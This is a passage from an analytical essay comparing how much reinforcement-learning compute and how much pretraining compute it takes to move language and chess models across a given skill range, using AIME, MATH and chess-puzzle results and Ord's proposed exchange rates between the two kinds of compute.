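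Larger models weren't always better for a given amount of compute. The 32-billion-parameter model initially did better than the 72-billion one because each step used less compute, so it could take more of them. The gains were mostly limited to mathematics, with little improvement on a programming test. RL compute used on mathematics therefore shouldn't count towards progress in programming unless there is evidence that the skill carries over.

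Tan and colleagues also tested whether repeating problems limits what a model can learn. Holding total training fixed, they found no significant drop in performance when each problem appeared up to 25 times, but clear overfitting at 100. Khatri and colleagues' standard runs of 16,000 GPU-hours made roughly ten passes through their problems, so repetition probably doesn't explain why those runs levelled off.

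### The case for a straight line

Because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight, as on OpenAI's charts, some researchers fit a line instead, which has fewer quantities to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of small models trained on chess, derives the line as a local approximation to the same S-curve. Its slope at any point is

points per order of magnitude = ln(10) × B × f × (1 − f) × (A − R_0)

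where f is again the fraction of the gain made so far. The slope is greatest at the halfway point. It stays above 84% of that maximum while f is between 0.3 and 0.7, then falls to 36% of it when f reaches 0.1 or 0.9. A line fitted near either end will therefore make RL look slower than one fitted in the middle.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared an S-curve with a straight line on AIME itself. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base in two separate GRPO runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other with 5,000 programming problems added. They fitted both shapes to the scores through step 200, then continued both runs to step 350 to see which prediction held.

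The next table converts their slopes into points per order of magnitude. The last column divides the gap between the low and high human marks by the slope. The low mark is 38% for 2024 and 41% for 2025, and the high mark is 73% for both years.

| Training data and exam | Before RL | Step 200 | S-curve asymptote | Points per order of magnitude | Width if the line continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
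| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% | 36.1% | 13.0 | 2.7 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 25.2% | 26.2% | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Mathematics and programming, AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 46.2% | 46.6% | 21.9 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics and programming, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 31.4% | 35.8% | 10.9 | 2.9 |

Only the mixed run on the 2024 exam passed the average entrant's score by step 200. If its score followed a straight line, the run would need 1.6 orders of magnitude of RL compute to go from the low mark to the high mark, close to R1-Zero's 1.5 to 1.8. If it followed the S-curve, it would level off at 46.6%, below the high mark. Both curves fit the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so the quality of the fit doesn't show which one would hold with more compute.

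In the later steps, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely than the mixed run did. The mixed run, which had the most promising slope, levelled off, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores on AIME and two other benchmarks.

For each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, the mixed run gained twice as many points on AIME 2024 as on AIME 2025, although human entrants found the 2025 papers slightly easier. The 2024 questions may have appeared in Qwen3's pretraining data, or the 2025 questions may have suited the model less well. With only 30 problems in each year, both explanations are plausible.

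Cheng and colleagues warn against reading a fitted asymptote as a true limit, and their results support the warning. For the mixed run on a programming benchmark, the asymptote was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in steps. The mathematics run had a fitted asymptote of 100% on an easier test, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. Their theoretical derivation, based on how RL shifts a model's choice of solution strategy, supports both curves only as approximations over a limited range.

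The S-curve and the line are competing guesses about what happens beyond the data, and Cheng and colleagues tested them over a range in which compute less than doubled. Other tests on language models covered only a slightly wider range.

| Experiment | Data used for the fit | Furthest test | Distance in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B model | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 0.30 |
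| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | Up to 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 0.45 |
| Tan and colleagues, an S-shaped alternative | First 30% of training | End of training | 0.52 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 200 steps | 350 steps, nearly twice the compute | Just under 0.30 |

Khatri and colleagues and Tan and colleagues predicted later results closely, but each test covered less than a third of the 2.0 to 2.3 orders of magnitude estimated from OpenAI's charts. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated further in their video-game study, which did not use language models.

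Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which Cheng and colleagues cite as support for the straight line, describes scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. This was true of both pass@1 and pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Both scores come from training problems, though accuracy on separate problems also rose smoothly. Meta doesn't describe fitting a line to early results and checking it against later ones, so the post supports the line as a description of its results but doesn't show that the line can predict later ones.

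Steps were also a poor measure of compute in Meta's run. The developers penalised long thinking, and on AIME the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, then began to lengthen its answers again. Compute per step presumably rose, fell and rose again with the number of tokens, so a trend that is straight when plotted against steps could be visibly curved when plotted against FLOP.

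### Why one run gives a width of one and OpenAI's chart gives three

The width from 10% to 90% is the range of compute over which a run makes the middle 80% of its own total gain, however small that gain is. In Cheng and colleagues' mixed run, the S-curve for AIME 2024 has a B of 1.56, which gives a width of 1.2 orders of magnitude. Over that range, the score rises from 17.5% to 43%, which is only slightly above the average entrant's score. That is a gain of 26 points, or about 21 per order of magnitude, compared with about 16 in OpenAI's charts and 19 to 23 for R1-Zero. The curve looks narrow mainly because the run covers a small part of the AIME scale.

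A fixed model with fixed settings also has a performance ceiling. To raise it, developers change something, such as the answer-length limit or the batch size, and the new curve usually takes more compute to rise. A series of steep curves, each with a higher ceiling and a later start, can therefore look like a single gentle line when plotted together. ScaleRL's standard run reaches 10% of its gain at about 800 GPU-hours, and its run with longer answers reaches 90% of its gain at about 36,000. Those two points are 1.65 orders of magnitude apart, although each run goes from 10% to 90% of its own gain in only about 1.0. OpenAI's o3 chart joins o1 and o3 in the same way.

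The o3 chart also begins much earlier in training. The ScaleRL fit leaves out the first 1,500 of 100,000 GPU-hours, which limits it to the last 1.8 orders of magnitude. The same portion of the o3 chart would show a gain of 28 points, compared with 62 for the full chart. Including those first hours in the ScaleRL fit makes little difference, because B stays at 1.70 when Khatri and colleagues fit all of the first 50,000 hours. But they took their first measurement after 100 of the run's 7,400 steps, so their measurements span only 1.9 orders of magnitude. They exclude any slow improvement before step 100 and whatever the model learned from worked solutions before RL began.

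These differences may not explain the whole gap. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the 8-billion-parameter model started at 25%, the standard ScaleRL run would have gained about 29 points per tenfold increase in compute between 10% and 90% of its total gain. That is nearly twice OpenAI's slope, though on a different test. A steeper curve would not be surprising, because ScaleRL combines improvements that other developers published mostly after o1.

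No controlled run with published AIME figures went from the average entrant's score to the olympiad qualifier's. Cheng and colleagues' mixed run came closest, but its score was levelling off 26 points short of the qualifier's. More RL compute alone might not have closed that gap. In the ScaleRL experiments, starting from a different pretrained model raised the performance ceiling more than any other change.

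## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

To find out how far the RL width depends on the pretrained model, researchers have to pretrain many models, apply the same RL to each, and compare the curves. This is very expensive with large language models, so Shen, Li and colleagues used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Their models have between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and learn from game records instead of web pages, but they go through the same training stages as a reasoning model.

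### Training a chess model in three stages

The games come from Lichess, a free chess site. Each move takes four tokens, which give the piece, its starting square, its destination and a flag for events such as check. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a game. Shen and colleagues pretrained 10 model sizes with 11 compute budgets, from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP. They removed every game that contained a position they later used for training or testing on puzzles.

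Chess game records contain no reasoning, so the model learns to reason during fine-tuning. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters proposed eight first moves and played several short continuations from each. The researchers merged these into a tree and wrote it out as a sequence of moves. The model being fine-tuned learned to write such a sequence as its entire chain of thought, then choose the line that a checker, such as a chess engine, judged best.

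RL then used GRPO, with 256 puzzles per step and 8 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Shen and colleagues started RL from 36 pretrained models in four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters. They counted 10 FLOP of RL compute per parameter per token, including 2 for comparing the model with its reference copy.

The test puzzles are sorted into five bins by difficulty. The main analysis uses 554 puzzles from the third and fourth bins, rated 1,600 to 2,400 on Lichess, because the models neither solve nor fail nearly all of them. No score on these puzzles corresponds to an average AIME entrant or an olympiad qualifier, so the study can show how an RL curve changes with the pretrained model but not how much RL compute separates those two levels.

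### Equal pretraining compute, unequal models

Models pretrained with the same amount of compute can be better or worse starting points for RL. *Chess-SFT-Models*, pavelslab-nyu's public release of the fine-tuned models, lists their scores before RL. The five models below each used about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP of pretraining.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
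| 20 million | 11 billion | 7.9% | 39.3% |
| 50 million | 4.6 billion | 18.4% | 60.9% |
| 100 million | 2.1 billion | 20.9% | 60.8% |
| 200 million | 1.1 billion | 17.8% | 56.5% |
| 680 million | 0.32 billion | 7.8% | 35.5% |

The smallest model had too few parameters to make good use of its data, and the largest had seen too few games. The pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen, is a better summary of the starting point.

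### A law for both stages

Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each RL run, with pass@1 on the vertical axis and the logarithm of RL compute on the horizontal one. They chose a line because most of their runs were too short to show where the S-curve used by Khatri and colleagues would level off. They then looked for properties of the pretrained model that predict the line's height and slope. The result is

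pass@1 = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10(C_RL) − 20)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute in FLOP. The function f gives the score at a reference level of 10^20 FLOP of RL:

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L)

The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with the logarithms of both T and N, but more strongly with T.

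Loss predicts a model's score after 10^20 FLOP of RL very well. When Shen and colleagues ranked the models by each measure, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.99. The slope, which is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute, is harder to predict. Its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84. When the fit was repeated leaving out one model size at a time, a tenfold increase in tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4.

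Shen and colleagues also tested the law on runs they had left out of the fit. It predicted scores with a typical error of about 2 percentage points, or 1 point when they supplied the measured loss instead of predicting it. The law was less good at predicting how much scores rose within a single run. In more than half of the runs, the version that also predicted the loss did worse than a flat line at the run's average score. This is a harsh test because some runs barely rose, but a width depends on the slope, which the law predicts less well than the overall score.

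### Buying the same gain in either stage

According to the fitted curves, a model with a pretraining loss of 0.50 solves 16.6% of the puzzles after 10^18 FLOP of RL and 20.4% after 10^19, a gain of 3.8 percentage points from a tenfold increase in RL compute.

More pretraining could produce the same gain. To score 20.4% with only 10^18 FLOP of RL, the model would need a loss of about 0.4845. In the study's fit, loss can't fall below 0.412 however much compute goes into pretraining, so the reducible part has to shrink from 0.088 to 0.0725. If the developer always chooses the best combination of model size and data, the reducible part falls as pretraining compute to the power 0.252. The required increase is

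(0.088 / 0.0725)^(1 / 0.252) ≈ 2.2

For this model, 2.2 times as much pretraining has the same effect as 10 times as much RL. The 2.2 could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.4 because the lowest possible loss is uncertain.

Whether more pretraining or more RL takes less additional compute depends on how much compute the model has already used in pretraining. Going from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP of RL adds 9 × 10^18 FLOP, while multiplying pretraining by 2.2 adds 1.2 times the original pretraining compute. Gaining the 3.8 points therefore takes less additional compute through pretraining if the original pretraining used less than about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and through RL if it used more.

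The exchange rate of 2.2 to 10 applies to chess, where loss falls much faster with additional data than it does in language. With the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for language models in 2022, the same proportional cut in reducible loss would take 3.5 times as much pretraining.

### How the width changes with the pretrained model

Repeating the calculation for other values of the loss shows how much the starting point matters. The last column is ten points divided by the gain per order of magnitude.

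| Pretraining loss | Pass@1 at 10^18 FLOP of RL | At 10^19 | At 10^20 | Points per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude for a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.50 | 16.6% | 20.4% | 24.2% | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.45 | 32.4% | 37.7% | 43.1% | 5.4 | 1.9 |

A better pretrained model starts with a higher score and improves faster during RL. With the same RL method and the same puzzles, gaining ten points takes an increase in RL compute of anywhere from about 70-fold to about 400,000-fold, depending on the pretrained model. The number of orders of magnitude of RL compute needed for a given improvement therefore depends on the pretrained model and the training recipe. DeepSeek's results on AIME fit this, since the same kind of RL carried R1-Zero past the high mark but not Qwen2.5-32B.

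The order of the widths in the table is more reliable than their exact values. The study's RL compute spans 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP, but no single run covers close to that range. In Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models*, the public release of the RL runs, most runs have their first checkpoint at step 100 and their last between steps 500 and 5,000, a span of 0.7 to 1.7 orders of magnitude. A model with 20 million parameters would have used only about 7 × 10^18 FLOP in 5,000 steps, even if every attempt had filled the length limit, so its score at the reference level of 10^20 FLOP is extrapolated by more than an order of magnitude. The 5.6 orders of magnitude in the first row are entirely hypothetical.

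The pretrained model also affects the highest score RL can reach. Shen and colleagues estimated this ceiling only for their smallest models, because the RL curves of the larger ones did not begin to flatten within the compute available. Across ten models with 20 million parameters, which differed only in the number of games in their pretraining data, the estimated ceiling on the four easier puzzle bins ranged from 12% to 47%. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. By these estimates, no amount of RL would bring the model with the lowest ceiling to a score of 30%, which some of the others could reach.

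### Dividing a budget between the stages

Pretraining has diminishing returns, and the first few orders of magnitude of RL compute are small in absolute terms, so a developer may do better to split its compute between the two even if pretraining improves both the level and the slope. Shen and colleagues looked for the best split by fixing a total compute budget, starting RL from each available checkpoint with whatever compute remained, and keeping the best result.

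For the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% of total training compute at small budgets to 32% at large ones. The researchers then used the joint law to score recipes they hadn't run, comparing 400 ways of splitting each budget. In these simulations, the best RL share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does.

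A short calculation explains why the shares fall in this range. If a stage has used C FLOP and gains m points per order of magnitude, one more FLOP gains m / (C × ln 10) points. At the best split, an extra FLOP is worth the same in both stages, which gives

C_RL / C_pre = m_RL / m_pre

RL share = m_RL / (m_RL + m_pre)

For the model with a loss of 0.50 and 10^18 FLOP of RL, the fitted curves give a gain of about 3.7 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute and 10.9 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The best RL share of compute is therefore about 25%. At a loss of 0.45, the gain from RL rises to 5.3 points, while the gain from pretraining falls to 9.8 because the loss is approaching its floor. The best RL share rises to 35%, which is somewhat higher than in the published simulations, though they also show the share rising.

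Many splits of compute between pretraining and RL come within half a percentage point of the best predicted score, so a developer who gave RL somewhat more or less than the ideal share would score only slightly lower. The whole range of near-optimal RL shares moves up as the budget grows, so the upward trend holds despite this uncertainty.

The trend might not continue to the scale of commercial models. The simulations extend to 2 billion parameters and 10^21 FLOP, a few thousand times less compute than DeepSeek spent on pretraining V3. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law without the largest model size they trained with RL, its error on that size was 4.8 points, about three times the error on the smaller sizes. They expect at least this much error beyond their data.

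The unit of compute also matters. The published shares are shares of FLOP, but the formula for the best share works for any unit of cost, as long as each stage's efficiency stays constant. For a developer who pays by the GPU-hour, the best share for RL is therefore about a quarter of the GPU-hours, using the slopes for a loss of 0.50. If the efficiency gap were as large as the one between DeepSeek's pretraining and R1-Zero's RL, that quarter would be only about 3% of the FLOP.

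### When the model gets sixteen attempts

These shares apply to pass@1. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of compute. RL raised pass@16 for the smallest models, quickly at first and then slowly, but for larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell.

More pretraining kept raising pass@16. Among the models that pavelslab-nyu released, increasing the 680-million-parameter model's pretraining data from 3.2 to 32 billion tokens raised its pass@16 from 71.9% to 80.4% before any RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, going from 5.3 to 53 billion tokens raised it from 37.3% to 49.8%. A developer who can check many candidate answers, as in a programming contest with test cases, would therefore want to devote a smaller share of compute to RL than one who needs the first answer to be right. Whether the flat curves mean that RL adds no new ability is a separate dispute.

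All 36 RL runs started from models fine-tuned with the same recipe, which may have influenced this result. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, another study of language models playing chess, found that the fine-tuning data affects how well the later RL works. Fine-tuning a model to directly name the best move led to effective RL and the strongest play, but the model's written reasoning no longer matched the moves it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves led to similarly strong play, with more stable RL and reasoning that matched the chosen moves.

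Shen and colleagues also report a fault in their fine-tuning. They meant to adjust how the models represent positions in a long text, but the change didn't take effect, so the models had to learn to handle long sequences without it. Correcting this improved the fine-tuned scores, especially for small models, so the comparison between sizes probably understates their performance a little.

### The check on a mathematics model

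To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% from mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and trained each one briefly while lowering the learning rate to zero, so that every checkpoint was a finished model. They then gave each model the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and up to 3,000 steps of RL on about 25,000 problems.

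The results followed the same pattern as in chess. Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the relationship became tighter as RL compute grew. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The researchers tested mainly on 500 problems held out from the RL training set, and also on MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

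This makes it much less likely that the link between pretraining and RL slope is peculiar to chess, but the check is narrow. All 14 checkpoints have the same number of parameters, so more tokens always came with lower loss, and the experiment can't separate their effects or confirm the chess law's result for model size. The tests are easier than AIME, and the model is hundreds of times smaller than the one behind R1-Zero. Shen and colleagues present the experiment as a qualitative case study and warn against using the chess exponents as predictions for language models.

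### Which pretraining data matters

The chess models all learned from the same kind of data, so more tokens always meant more relevant tokens. Language models can differ in the kind of data they are trained on as well as the amount. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) tested this by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applying RL to intermediate checkpoints without fine-tuning them first.

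RL began to work surprisingly early in pretraining, raising pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the outcome was unreliable, and some repeats of the same run failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched fine-tuning followed by RL, as long as the fine-tuning data had only one worked solution per problem.

RL from the same checkpoints was less effective on the harder MATH problems. To improve the results, Bansal and colleagues tried pretraining a model four times as large on the same text and, separately, mixing another 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning into the small model's pretraining data. The larger model scored higher before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than the small one. The additional text substantially increased the gain from RL and raised pretraining compute by only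 20%, while the larger model needed four times the original pretraining compute.

Two models pretrained with equal compute could therefore have quite different RL widths on AIME if one was trained on much more mathematics. For the same reason, pretraining loss is of limited use as a predictor. Loss on general text could fall because a model has become better at predicting news articles, which would do little for its RL curve in mathematics. The chess law avoids this problem because its models are both pretrained and tested on chess.

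Bansal and colleagues trained every run until it stopped improving and asked whether RL helped at all. Shen and colleagues asked whether the compute would have helped more in pretraining, and found that starting RL from a weakly pretrained model gives limited gains. Both findings can be true, because RL can lift a weak model from 2% to 18% and still be a poor use of limited compute. Since Bansal and colleagues didn't hold compute fixed, their results indicate how much RL can add to a given model, but not how many orders of magnitude of compute it takes.

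### Diminishing returns and the limits of RL

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models with 1 or 4 billion parameters, using pretraining, continued pretraining on specialised text, fine-tuning and RL. They found that excessive pretraining and excessive training in the later stages both brought diminishing returns, and that continued pretraining was crucial for connecting the two. The chess law could explain the diminishing returns from pretraining. If the score after RL depends on pretraining loss, and each extra unit of pretraining compute reduces loss by less than the last, then the gains in the score after RL must eventually shrink too. Diminishing returns therefore don't necessarily mean that long pretraining makes a model harder to improve with RL.

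*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) gives an example of a gap in pretraining that RL didn't overcome. The researchers used RL to train general language models, which had learned about chess only incidentally, to play the game. A separate network already trained on chess graded the quality of each move. These grades often worked better as rewards than a simple 0 or 1, but every model levelled off far below expert strength. The researchers traced this limit to the pretrained models' poor understanding of chess.

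## The same skill range measured in pretraining compute and in total compute

In chess, roughly doubling pretraining compute had the same effect as a tenfold increase in RL compute. Making the same comparison on the AIME requires an estimate of how much more pretraining compute a model would have needed, without RL, to go from the average entrant's 38% to the olympiad qualifier's 73%. There is little evidence for such an estimate, because developers turned to RL before pretraining alone had brought a model to 73%.

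### Pretraining alone on the AIME

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the most useful pair of models here. Neither had RL for reasoning, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the largest model the company had pretrained. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.5, it described unsupervised learning and reasoning as two separate ways to improve a model and gave GPT-4.5 as an example of the first. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks" (*OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter).

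It still solved 36.7% of AIME 2024 by OpenAI's figures, or 11 problems out of 30, up from GPT-4o's 9.3%. That is just under the low mark. OpenAI's largest pretrained model of the time had only reached the bottom of the range, so any estimate of how much pretraining compute the rest of the range spans is an extrapolation.

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. According to Ord, each whole step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100, so half a step suggests a factor of 10. The factor could be larger. Ord puts the pretraining behind o3, probably that of GPT-4o, at about 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100 GPUs running for three months at 40% of its theoretical speed would supply about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 30 times as much.

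Better data and methods also contributed to the gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. At the threefold rate, a developer who kept GPT-4o's methods for the nine months between the two releases would have needed 2.3 times as much compute to match the later model's score.

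| Growth in pretraining from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Points per order of magnitude | Width from 38% to 73%, straight line | Width, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 27 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 times, plus 2.3 times from methods | 20 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 30 times | 19 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 30 times, plus 2.3 times from methods | 15 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The RL width for the same skill range was 2.0 to 2.3 orders of magnitude in OpenAI's charts and 1.5 to 1.8 in R1-Zero's record. Skill therefore probably rose at least as much with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute as with each tenfold increase in OpenAI's RL compute. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison depends heavily on 30 questions. The straight-line width in the first row would be 0.9 if GPT-4.5 had solved three more of them and 2.0 if it had solved three fewer.

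RL may also have contributed to GPT-4.5's score. The model's training data included text generated by smaller models, and OpenAI already had o1 by then. DeepSeek-V3's chat model shows how much training on a reasoning model's output can help. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on output from an early version of R1, and it scored 39.2% on the same exam with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, perhaps a hundredth of GPT-4.5's.

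### Pretraining alone on MATH

The MATH benchmark has scores for a longer series of purely pretrained models, and for people too. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 of its problems each, with an hour to solve them by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. A former USAMO contestant and a three-time gold medallist at the international olympiad each solved 18, so 90% is the obvious high mark. The low mark could be 40% or 75%, depending on what one expects of a competent student, though 75% is closer to the level of an AIME entrant. These marks are rough because each comes from only one or two people answering 20 questions.

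Google's Minerva models, from 2022, predate reasoning RL. To make them, Google took three sizes of an existing language model, each pretrained on about 780 billion tokens, and continued pretraining on mathematical text.

| Minerva model | Approximate total pretraining | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 14.1% |
| 62 billion | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 27.6% |
| 540 billion | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 33.6% |

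Minerva's score rose 19.5 points over 1.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, a gain of 0.65 in log-odds per order of magnitude. At that rate, going from 40% to 90% would take about 4 orders of magnitude, and going from 75% to 90% would take about 1.7. Both estimates are extrapolations, because no Minerva model reached 40% with a single answer per problem.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models reach higher scores. They were all trained on about 18 trillion tokens, so their pretraining compute is roughly proportional to their size. Scores rise from 35.0% at 1.5 billion parameters to 62.1% at 72 billion, again a gain of about 0.66 in log-odds per order of magnitude of compute. The agreement with Minerva is encouraging, although Qwen2.5's pretraining data included synthetic mathematics and possibly some of the test problems. Even the 72-billion-parameter model is well short of 90%. DeepSeek-V3's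 chat model reached 90% on a subset of MATH, with the same help from R1 as on the AIME.

The Chinese Qwen2.5 and American Minerva model families differ far more in their scores at a given amount of compute than in how fast their scores rise with compute. The smallest Qwen2.5 model in this comparison scored higher than the largest Minerva model with about a sixteenth of the compute.

### How better data and methods move the pretraining curve

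A pretraining width measured between models of different dates therefore reflects both more compute and better use of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and model design by training small models on every combination of yearly data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and better model design to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44 times, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, which is as large as the pretraining widths on the AIME. However, the tests were easy, and Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity.

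Pretraining loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text they hadn't seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

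Extra compute alone is unlikely to explain that. Suppose OpenAI's pretraining compute grew fourfold a year before the break, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, and that loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute. With unchanged methods, compute would then have to grow by 4.3 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of nearly 20,000, for the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast. But the flat period before the break may have been the anomaly, since OpenAI may not have kept up fourfold growth then. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that the company is widely understood to have failed to scale pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research at once while catching up on compute.

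The record doesn't show how wide the pretraining range is now, because its horizontal axis shows dates, not compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on that axis. The width also depends heavily on the lowest loss any model could reach, which is unknown. With the Hoffmann exponents for language models, going from a loss of 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 3 times the compute if that floor is zero and about 19 times if it is 0.5. The shape of the curve is also in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's worry that it is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

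### Ord's exchange rates

Ord compares RL with pretraining by a different route, through inference compute. The argument has two rates and a product:

10 × RL compute ≈ 3 × inference compute

1,000 × inference compute ≈ 100 × pretraining compute

1,000,000 × RL compute ≈ 100 × pretraining compute

By the first rate, each tenfold increase in inference is worth a hundredfold increase in RL, so a thousandfold increase in inference is worth a millionfold increase in RL. Since a hundredfold increase in pretraining corresponds to one step in the GPT series, RL would have to grow a millionfold to produce the same step. Ord calls this "breathtakingly inefficient".

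#### From RL to inference

The rate of 10 to 3 comes from the slopes of the two o1 plots. A tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16 points, and a tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 30. Tenfold more RL compute is therefore worth about 3.3 to 3.5 times more inference compute, close enough to 3 that the difference hardly matters. Ord finds a similar inference slope, from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in compute, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on an AIME benchmark and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For other combinations of model and test, scores flatten sooner or rise more slowly.

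Ord also compares finished models at equal answer lengths. o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which matches the slope on the RL training plots, since o3 had ten times as much RL. But the two methods should agree only if answers hardly lengthened during training, and they probably did lengthen. The slope on the training plots would then include some benefit from inference, which a comparison at equal length removes. o3 also had newer training data, so RL may not explain the whole difference.

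GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks, but this can't be used to test the rate, because Ord inferred a tenfold increase in RL compute for GPT-5 from that saving.

Extra inference cannot always substitute for RL. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that benefit from extra thinking only up to the largest amount they used on a task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. For the first kind, inference past that limit cannot replace RL, because only more training with longer thinking would raise the limit. The rate of 10 to 3 can therefore hold only where both kinds of compute still help.

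#### From inference to pretraining

Ord cites two studies that predate reasoning models for his rate of 1,000 times the inference to 100 times the training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained agents to play the board game Hex and let them search ahead before each move. Ten times as much training reduced the search needed by a factor of about 15. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training would be worth about 225 times the inference, well below 1,000. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, surveys several techniques and reports that replacing one order of magnitude of training takes roughly one to two orders of magnitude more inference. Ord's figure is in the middle of that range.

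Jones's agents also learned entirely by RL, through self-play, so the "training" in that study is RL compute. A tenfold increase in it was worth 15 times the inference compute, compared with 3 times on OpenAI's charts. Hex is very different from language, so the result doesn't refute the lower figure, but it is also weak evidence of what pretraining is worth.

#### Testing the product

We can compare RL with pretraining without using the two rates by dividing the orders of magnitude of RL compute needed for an improvement by the orders of magnitude of pretraining compute needed for the same improvement. On the AIME, the o3 chart and the GPT-4.5 comparison give between 1.0 and 2.3 orders of magnitude of RL compute for each order of magnitude of pretraining compute. The chess study provides another check.

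| Basis | Orders of RL per order of pretraining | RL increase worth 100 times the pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's two rates | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| Ord's RL rate with Jones's inference rate | 2.4 | 50,000 |
| Chess, at a pretraining loss of 0.50 | 2.9 | 700,000 |
| AIME, o3 chart against GPT-4.5 | 1.0–2.3 | 100–40,000 |

In every row, RL compute grows at least as much as pretraining compute for the same gain, so the direction of Ord's claim looks right. The factor of a million is less well supported, because squaring a rate magnifies any error in it and only the AIME row, which has faults, compares the two kinds of training on a language model and one exam.

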